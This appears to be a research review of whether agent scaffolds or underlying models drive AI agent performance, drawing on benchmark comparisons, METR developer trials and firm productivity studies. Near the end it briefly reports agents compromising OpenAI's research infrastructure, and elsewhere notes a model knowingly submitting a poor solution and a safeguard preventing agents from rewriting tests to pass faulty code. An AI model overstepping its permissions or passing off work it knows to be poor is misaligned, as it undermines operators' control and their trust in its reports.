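| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 |

Only Sol's 7.3-point gain at medium effort was statistically significant. Raising a single Sol agent's effort to the maximum added 11.4 points but cost more than running the medium-effort team. A single Opus agent at medium effort scored higher than either Sol team and cost less than half as much as the more expensive team.

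Teams of agents can do much better than agents working separately when one agent's discovery helps the others. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents with no assigned roles shared their findings through a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of k agents did as well as 4k independent ones. In another test, agents tried to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working together got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four working separately and 2,461 for the best human entry. But independent agents could do better when computing was limited or there was no clear measure of progress.

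Even with a clear measure, teams of agents don't always save money. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that four Claude Haiku 4.5 agents sharing a record of attempts reached good solutions sooner than one agent, but not at lower cost.

How a team of agents divides the work also matters. Fortune (2025) reports that in a Google study, a team with a coordinator did 80% better in relative terms than a single agent on financial analysis, and a team without one did 57% better. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports that teams did worse than single agents in some other set-ups.

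### Agent teams in mathematics

In December 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about class groups. A class group measures how far a number system departs from the rule that every whole number factorises into primes in only one way. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Cogentic, a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, produced the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

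*谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how Cogentic works. A coordinator splits the problem into several lines of attack, and separate agents attempt a proof along each. Some reviewing agents check individual drafts for errors, while others compare drafts for shared mistakes. Reviewers treat every step as wrong until they have checked it. If a draft fails, Cogentic keeps any intermediate results that survive a second check and records which approaches failed.

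Cogentic first improved a bound that had stood for 26 years, then proved that the average in question was finite, and finally found its exact value, 2. Pagano worked out the main idea from the agents' proof only after that. He turned it into a more general method and gave it back to the agents, which led to further results. Cogentic also translated the main theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

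Neither account describes a run in which the same Gemini 4 model tackled the problem as a single agent with the same amount of computing, so it is unclear how much the model, the tooling, the computing and Pagano each contributed to the proof. Cogentic's record of checked results probably helped on such a long proof, since a single agent could lose earlier progress when its context window filled up. But a single agent can also save notes, and a model this capable might have found the proof without a team.

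In November 2026 Cogentic also produced six papers from the original problem statements with no mathematicians involved, as 杨 reported in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (2026). One gave the first method of factoring whole numbers that provably takes less than exponential time without relying on random choices or unproven assumptions. Human guidance can't explain those results, but a stronger model still could. Running an older Gemini model in Cogentic, and the new one alone on the same budget, would do much to show whether it does.

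Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork* reports that human experts took part in all of Google's November 2026 results from /teamwork, a feature of its coding product Antigravity, which makes those results harder to interpret. Checking is the part of /teamwork with the clearest purpose. Cornelißen (2026), in *Antigravity*, describes agents that work in parallel and have their solutions checked by test suites, simulators or Lean. When the agents move a large program to new code, the new version has to pass the original tests, which the agents cannot rewrite to make a faulty version pass.

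## 2025 and 2026: the same model in different scaffolds

The 2023 forecasters expected better scaffolds to make each attempt at a task more successful, not just to allow more attempts. From 2025, researchers tested this by running the same model in several scaffolds, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Switching scaffolds sometimes barely changed a model's score and sometimes doubled it, depending in large part on how well the weaker scaffold worked.

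### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

An agent's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR runs agents on tasks of known length and fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here, t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function with σ(0) = 50%. With base-2 logarithms, β = 1 and a horizon of two hours, the agent would complete 73% of one-hour tasks and 12% of eight-hour tasks. In its first study of time horizons, in March 2025, METR estimated that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

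METR takes most of its measurements in two scaffolds of its own. One is a version of the simple ReAct loop. The other, Triframe, calls the model in three stages before each action. One call suggests a strategy, several propose actions and several more rate them. Sceptics thought that measurements in these scaffolds must understate what models could do, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex.

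In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. To allow for chance, it recalculated the time horizons on bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, about what two equally good scaffolds would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

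These percentages indicate which scaffold is probably better but don't measure the size of the difference, which could still be moderate. METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Each product was therefore compared with the better of METR's two scaffolds for its model, which made it slightly harder for the product to come out ahead.

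METR quadrupled Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code to 32 million per task, and the time horizon barely changed. The original budgets, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, could have held the products back, since Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million.

Some failures occurred because these products were run without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work, though no one was there to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 identified its solution as poor at the last step of a four-step plan but submitted it anyway. METR thought that small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, might help moderately. It also thought that GPT-5-Codex, a model more closely matched to Codex, might do much better there than GPT-5. It doubted that the time horizon would more than double, though even a doubling would be a large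 effect.

METR had seen no major improvement in earlier trials either, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 in Claude Code and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex. Time horizons rose with only a simple loop around the models, so the rise came mostly from new models.

### Swaps that changed little

A difference between two scaffolds means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same scaffold. Liu and Han (2026) measured both in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode (an open-source coding agent) and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%.

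A test of 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, so it can't rule out a useful gain. Liu and Han therefore ran four of the models on most of the remaining tasks. Averaged over those four, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% range from 0.9 points lower to 1.2 points higher. Yet the two scaffolds are very different. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

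Their repeated runs also show how easily chance can look like a scaffold effect. When they first tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no more than 0.2 points separated its best scaffold from its worst. On the repeat, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which would have counted as statistically significant if Liu and Han had run the test only that once.

Three other studies each compared three scaffolds on different tasks and found similarly small differences. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models on 642 software tasks, after correcting or removing many faulty ones. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) used 50 command-line tasks. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) used 100 investment banking tasks that took bankers five hours on average, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet.

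| Study | Model | Gap between best and worst scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, 391 coding tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 points |
| Dan and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | 0.9 points |
| Dan and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 1.7 points |
| Dan and colleagues | Inkling | 7.5 points |
| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 | up to 8 points |
| Lau and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3 points |
| Lau and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 2.2 points |

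Both models scored between 52 and 57 out of 100 in the banking evaluation, so a lack of room to improve cannot explain why the scaffolds' results were so close. Scores did rise significantly when the prompt included the conventions and formatting rules that an experienced banker would already know. Adding these is also tooling, but someone with that expertise has to write them.

Dan and colleagues attributed 32% of the variation in results to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold. Another 0.4% came from particular pairings of model and scaffold, and the remaining 65% was variation between runs on the same task. The model therefore accounted for about nine times as much of the variation as the scaffold, but that ratio depends on which models and scaffolds they compared. All three models were strong, and most of their scores were close to 100%. Including a weak model would have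 raised the model's share, as a faulty scaffold would have raised the scaffold's. Liu and Han cite another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, which covers a wider range of models. Its scores differed by up to 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and by up to 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold.

Scaffolds had a much larger effect on cost. Vats and Golev found that one scaffold could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but only 8% more with Opus 5.5 on the hardest tasks. Better tooling can therefore save money even where it doesn't solve more tasks.

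### Scores that a scaffold ruined

The largest difference came from changing the adapter, the software that passes a benchmark's tasks to the agent and collects its answers. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, on 350 bug-fixing tasks. The model solved 19.3% with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a full one. Liu and Han quote 19.1% and 73.4%, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.

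With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of the model's patches were in a form that the benchmark could not apply to the code. The model solved about 62% of the remaining tasks, not far below its score with the full adapter. The full adapter quadrupled the score mainly by preventing good work from being lost, rather than by making the model better at fixing bugs. It collected the changes from the project's files instead of relying on the agent's final message.

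CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. The CORE-Bench team also runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many models in standard scaffolds. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post, compares the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
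| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

A gain of 36 points for Opus 4.5 is larger than most gains from a new model. But Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower than its predecessor in CORE-Agent, which suggests CORE-Agent limited the newer model. The team thought CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. METR tested the same model in the same product and found no gain over a simple loop. METR used different tasks, so the results are not strictly comparable, but if CORE-Agent was a poor baseline, that would explain much of the difference.

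The researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had alerted the team to Claude Code's higher score, also found grading errors. Correcting them raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. Because those 17 points came from the grading corrections, the fair comparison between scaffolds is 42% with 78%.

The leaderboard's largest gaps also involve a weak scaffold. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on disclosing scaffolds, cite the leaderboard's results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the leaderboard's own general-purpose agent. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and the gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points. SWE-agent dates from 2024 and is fairly simple by later standards. So these gaps are better evidence that a general-purpose agent can be bad at coding than that an advanced scaffold can greatly outperform a competent one.

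A scaffold can sharply lower a model's score without causing crashes. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a benchmark of office-style work spread over several simulated days. The model scored about 12 out of 100 in both Codex and a small scaffold called Pi, but 70 in OpenCode. At least 99% of the runs in Codex and Pi ended normally, compared with 88% in OpenCode, so an evaluator who checked only for crashes would have blamed the model for the low scores.

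Another explanation the CORE-Bench team gave for its result was that Anthropic might have trained its newer models to work well in Claude Code. Liu and Han cite an experiment that supports the general idea. Models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less. But the companies' own scaffolds did not always do best. On the hardest tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better in DeepSeek's own scaffold than in the others.

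When a model depends on a scaffold that is familiar from training, only part of the gain from using that scaffold comes from tooling. Moving the model into the scaffold doesn't change its weights, but the scaffold helps because of the model's earlier training.

### Gains over a scaffold that already worked

Some large effects don't come from broken baselines. *When Agents Fail* also includes LOCA-Bench, a test of planning with long inputs, on which Codex was the best of four scaffolds for every model tested. It beat the next best by about 20 points with DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.7, 15 with a small Qwen model and 63 with MiniMax M3. Bad baselines could explain this only if all three other scaffolds were faulty with all four models. A scaffold controls what stays in the context window, so good design could plausibly matter when inputs are long.

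This is some of the best evidence from the recent experiments in the forecasters' favor. But Codex did badly elsewhere, with MiniMax M3 solving 31% of hard SWE-bench tasks in it and 63% in OpenCode. A user could gain a great deal by choosing the right scaffold for each kind of work, but would first have to find out which one is right.

Starace's 28-point gap on GAIA, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, is weaker evidence. The gap was 14 points in his main analysis, which counted runs spoiled by a software fault as failures instead of excluding them. In the same analysis, the gaps were 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty had missing runs.

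He had also planned to let the models reason before answering but left this off to control costs. Two of his scaffolds had the model write a plan first, which may have replaced some of the missing reasoning. Liu and Han saw a similar pattern with a small Qwen model. When they turned off its reasoning, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the two more elaborate scaffolds. Most users would leave reasoning on, so if a scaffold is making up for its absence, the gap in scores overstates the scaffold's practical value.

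Limits on a run can also make a scaffold look better or worse designed than it is. The clearest difference Liu and Han found was for Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. When a response reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way, 33 failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 runs, although chance could explain the increase. The fault is in the scaffold, but changing a single setting might fix much of it.

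Internet access can distort a comparison too. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the actual repair from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the internet. Otherwise, a scaffold that made it easier to search the web could have looked better at programming.

Zhang and colleagues, who criticize undisclosed scaffolds, argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. They point out that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold, but moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code added 9.5 points. They also report that GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a command-line benchmark, rose from 69.7% to 77.0% after software automatically revised its scaffold. These are substantial gains over scaffolds that already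 worked, although developers can tailor such revisions to the benchmark.

Their argument is sound as a warning about leaderboards, because a modest change of scaffold can easily reorder models that are almost equally good. But it doesn't follow that scaffolds have contributed more than models to progress over time. Models released in the same season differ much less from one another than from those released two years earlier.

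The critics also said it would count against them if an experiment varied both model and scaffold on long tasks, used models of comparable ability, and found more variation between models than between scaffolds. Dan and colleagues' experiment comes close. It found more variation between models even when the effects of particular model-scaffold pairings were added to the scaffold's share. But it tested only three models, two of which scored near the maximum, so it does not decisively refute the critics.

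### Whether better models gain less

Hu and colleagues tested whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With DeepSeek, the advantage was small for the earliest model, larger for those in the middle and only 0.6 points for the strongest, V4-Pro. Apparently, a model has to be good enough to use an elaborate scaffold, but a very good model can do most of the same work without one.

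Zheng and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The gap between two of their scaffolds, Hermes Agent and GenericAgent, was 10 points with GLM 5.1 and 24 points with the weaker Qwen 3.6-flash.

Very small models can depend heavily on their scaffold. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for models that run on a home computer. The scaffold checks that the required files exist before it lets the model finish, and it blocks repeated actions. On tasks scored from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.886 across four models, while the best of three other scaffolds averaged 0.631. With the smallest model, the scores were 0.821 and 0.271. Most of the other scaffolds' failures were tasks the model abandoned or never started.

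A second study, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026), covers four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Of 357 usable runs across five scaffolds, 127 produced none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally. Removing the rule against repeated actions lowered the smallest model's score by 0.411. AutoGPT also repeated actions in 2023. Mowshowitz had thought the problem would be easy to fix, and a simple rule did help these small models a great deal.

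Wang and Huang wrote both the scaffold and the tasks, so independent tests might find a smaller advantage. They also concluded that they could not tell from four model sizes whether the benefit grows or shrinks with size. One scaffold required a reply format that none of the small models could produce, which could make the benefit seem to grow with size. At the largest size, two scaffolds both reached the maximum score on eight of the 18 tasks, which could make the benefit seem to shrink.

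Hu and colleagues' result for open-ended work was the opposite of their result for bug fixing. They used ProgramBench, in which an agent gets a working program without its source code and must write one that behaves the same way. Weaker models gained little or nothing from OpenCode, while the strongest made clear gains.

| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
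| NanoHarness | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

The researchers built NanoHarness, an extension of mini-SWE-agent, to test one component at a time. Special tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points for Qwen and 3.5 for DeepSeek. Helper agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 and 4.5. General-purpose helper agents lowered the scores. Compressing the history to save space also lowered them, by 4.9 and 3.9 points. When the task was to imitate the data-processing program jq, Qwen ran the original 133 times in mini-SWE-agent and passed 25% of the tests, compared with 43 runs and 68% in NanoHarness.

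Some of these gains may come from fitting the scaffold to the benchmark, since ProgramBench requires comparing two programs. Hu and colleagues also cut the step limit from 1,000 to 300, which may have penalised the simpler scaffold, and turned off the models' extended reasoning. Even so, OpenCode and Claude Code are general-purpose products, and both added more than 7 points for the strongest models, which is inconsistent with a steady decline in the value of tooling.

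Hu and colleagues suggest that recent models need less help with bug fixing because developers trained them on it. If so, tooling adds most on work that a model can nearly do but has not yet learned to organise for itself. Starace's result is consistent with this, since on GAIA's harder questions the strongest Claude model had the largest gap. Tooling may add less once developers train models on such work too.

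### One model in successive releases

Developers constantly revise their scaffolds, and comparing old and new releases on a fixed model directly tests whether those revisions improve performance over time. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, with the same model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They found no statistically significant improvement, although token use nearly doubled. Some early releases did better than later ones.

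The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, averaging 30.5%, which left plenty of room for improvement, according to *Don't Blame the LLM*, a blog summary of the study. The correlation between release order and score was slightly positive, at 0.21, but chance would produce one at least that far from zero about 23% of the time. With 50 tasks, the researchers could have missed a slow gain of a few points, but probably not steady growth of the size forecasters had expected.

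Releases with more new features tended to solve more tasks, but they also used more tokens. Changes to how the scaffold managed context or communicated with the model were the most likely to make results worse. The code behind every documented decline had passed the project's automatic tests, which checked whether the software ran correctly but not whether the agent still did its job well. Developers may therefore have been cancelling out their improvements with faults they did not notice.

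Liu and Han ran a smaller test of the same kind with a stronger model. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in a current release of Claude Code, and a release from a year earlier came within one task of that. Removing the file-editing tools or the command line made no larger difference. A test this small could miss a gain of several points, but it showed no sign that a year of work on Claude Code had made Opus 5 much better at these tasks.

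Both tests used models much newer than GPT-4, and GPT-4 needed more help with the things scaffolds do. Its closest substitute in these experiments is DeepSeek-V3, which is roughly comparable to GPT-4o. On bug fixing, OpenCode, a scaffold from 2026, helped DeepSeek-V3 more than it helped the strongest DeepSeek model, but this was not true on ProgramBench. Modern tooling can therefore improve an older model on familiar work like bug fixing, but DeepSeek-V3 could not make use of it on ProgramBench, which is harder.

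## 2023 to 2026: evidence from deployment

Benchmark scores don't reliably show whether a new scaffold saves people time or helps them finish their work. Sales and usage figures can't show this either, because companies often release a new model and new tooling together. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the Codex scaffold to speed up computer use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the two changes together made tasks on Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, 1.9 times as fast as with GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, another benchmark, OpenAI credits the new model with cutting the time per task from about 75 minutes to 40, also a factor of 1.9. The benchmarks are too different to subtract one gain from the other, so the scaffold's share of the Mind2Web speedup is unknown.

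Clear practical gains from tooling on fixed models, such as AlphaEvolve's savings for Google, are rare. The test of legal research tools scored answers and did not measure lawyers' work. Most field studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they measure the model and its tooling together.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 issues from large open-source projects, such as the Haskell compiler. They had contributed to their projects for about five years on average. METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. METR paid for Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and most participants used it, mainly with Claude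 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet.

In the trial, issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected to be about 24% faster with AI, and afterwards they believed they had been about 20% faster. Economists had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts had forecast 38%, according to the trial's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

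Screen recordings suggested several reasons. The developers often already knew the fix, so explaining the problem to a model could take longer than typing it. They also had to check the model's output and repair it when it was wrong.

A fairly capable agent can slow an expert down. Suppose a task takes T hours by hand, instructing the agent and checking its work take c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the developer starts again by hand after a failure, the expected time is c + (1 − p)T, so the agent saves time only if c is less than pT. If the agent succeeds half the time, instructing and checking it must take less than 30 minutes for an expert who could fix the issue in one hour, but could take almost two hours for a newcomer who would need four.

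Benchmark scores measure how often a model succeeds, but not how much effort it takes to check its work. Becker suggests that developers might need 95% to 99% reliability before they could accept a model's work without much checking, though the trial did not measure that threshold.

Becker also points out that METR puts a lot of effort and tokens into getting good results from its own agents, and that Cursor may not have gotten as much out of the same models. Better tooling might therefore have reduced the slowdown. The trial didn't test this, because it compared AI with no AI rather than different scaffolds with each other.

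The choice of tasks may also have affected the results. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes keeping some important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended projects, where AI might have helped more.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

This problem became much worse in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

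| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR (2026) considers the second trial's results unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, and another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

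These choices probably removed the people and tasks that AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than its estimate. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), finds speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context. Its overall figure of 20% uses values deliberately chosen to favour AI, so it is not a best guess.

Even a reliable estimate would not have shown what tooling contributed. Between the two trials, agents such as Claude Code and Codex became common, but the models also improved and developers had more practice with them.

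In METR's May 2026 survey, 349 technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts that the effect is that large, and there is good reason to be cautious about such self-reports, since participants in the first trial misjudged even whether AI was helping or hindering them.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. If both groups used the same scaffold, the gain came from the model. A similar experiment could measure the effect of tooling by fixing the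 model and randomly assigning the scaffold, but none of METR's three trials did this.

### Counting hours of work in the Codex repository

Epoch AI looked for a speedup in finished work instead. It studied OpenAI's public code for Codex, where engineers submit each change as a pull request, a set of edits for others to review. For each of 7,524 accepted pull requests, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make the same change without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate, split it evenly across the days contributors worked on the change, and added up each person's hours for each day. The table covers 41 core contributors.

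| Quarter | Days of work by one person | At least 12 hours' worth | At least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours' work by hand in a day, so the last column is a sign that AI was doing a lot of the work. The first quarter's 2.0% represents only two days, which makes it a poor starting point. The share rose about ninefold from the second half of 2025 to the spring of 2026.

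The estimates are rough. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also treats the hours as an upper bound on the time saved, and Cunningham and Whitfill formalize the reason in *Formal Uplift* (2026). In their model, a worker with a fixed amount of time chooses which tasks to do, and AI changes that choice by making some tasks much quicker. Suppose an engineer with an agent builds an elaborate settings page in an hour, when it would have taken two days by hand. Without the agent, the engineer might have built a plain page in two hours. Epoch's method would count the two days, but the engineer has gained much less.

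The timing of the increase suggests that better models caused it. The share of 24-hour days rose fivefold between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, thought in January that those two models had suddenly opened up "a whole bunch of much harder coding problems". But the engineers in Epoch's study were also improving a scaffold that they could use themselves. Better models are still the likelier explanation, because tests of successive scaffold releases on a fixed model had found little or no gain, though those tests did not use Codex.

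### OpenAI's research agents

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examined how agents were changing the company's own research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

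Much more than tooling changed in those seven months. OpenAI's models improved, and its researchers used agents far more. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) put the median researcher's use in mid-August at more than $600 a day at list prices. By October the median was $2,400. Agents were also running for longer, at 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 3.1 across the research organisation in August.

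The researchers also changed what they delegated, which can change the success rate even if the agents stay the same. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, raising the share of training-run checks from 10% to 40% would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47%.

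Monitoring was one of the uses that grew most noticeably between January and August. Researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level work, which may have lowered the success rate. OpenAI's figures are good evidence that its agents became more useful to it, but we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from the model, the tooling or the researchers' choice of tasks.

The September report also shows that agents still needed human help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

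Anthropic's figures are also hard to divide between gains from tooling and gains from better models. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude produced some of the ratings used for these figures.

### More code, but not much more software

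The largest of these studies from outside the AI companies is Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which uses records of coding, project management and meetings from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted it with changes at firms that had not yet. They studied agents separately from assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types or answer questions in a chat.

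| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more | 30% more |
| Commits (saved changes) | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more | 23% more |

All three increases were statistically significant for agents, but for assistants only the increase in commits was. Moving from an assistant to an agent is partly a change of tooling, so the forecasters would have predicted the larger gains from agents. But firms also adopted agents later, when models were better, and a scaffold that lets a model work alone is of little use until the model can do so reliably.

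The extra code did not lead to a clear increase in finished work. Chen and Stratton found small, statistically insignificant increases in the number of issues and larger projects firms completed. For agents, they could rule out an increase of more than 12%. The issues did not seem to get larger either. Code review was the bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

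Another study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern with larger numbers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by only 30%. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

### What tooling gives users that scores miss

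Tooling can make an agent more useful without making it more likely to succeed, by reducing the time a person spends on instructions and checking (c in the calculation above). With only a chat window, a programmer has to find the relevant code, paste it in, copy the answer back and run the tests. A scaffold with access to the files can do all of that. Benchmarks usually give every agent the files it needs, so they don't measure this benefit.

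Giving agents access to internal systems can also save colleagues' time. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help with failed experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. A model that could not inspect the infrastructure would have helped much less, however well it could code.

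The amount of attention an agent needs matters more than how long it runs. A person who spends five minutes supervising an hour-long run has the other 55 minutes for something else. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once, which would be impractical if each kept stopping to ask questions. Benchmarks without a user can penalise a design that suits people. GPT-5's offers to do more work counted against it in METR's test of Codex, although a user at a real job could have accepted them.

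An agent's permissions determine how often it has to stop for approval. In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer had to make only one decision, whereas a stricter scaffold might have required approval for every command. Broad permissions also carry risks. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions.

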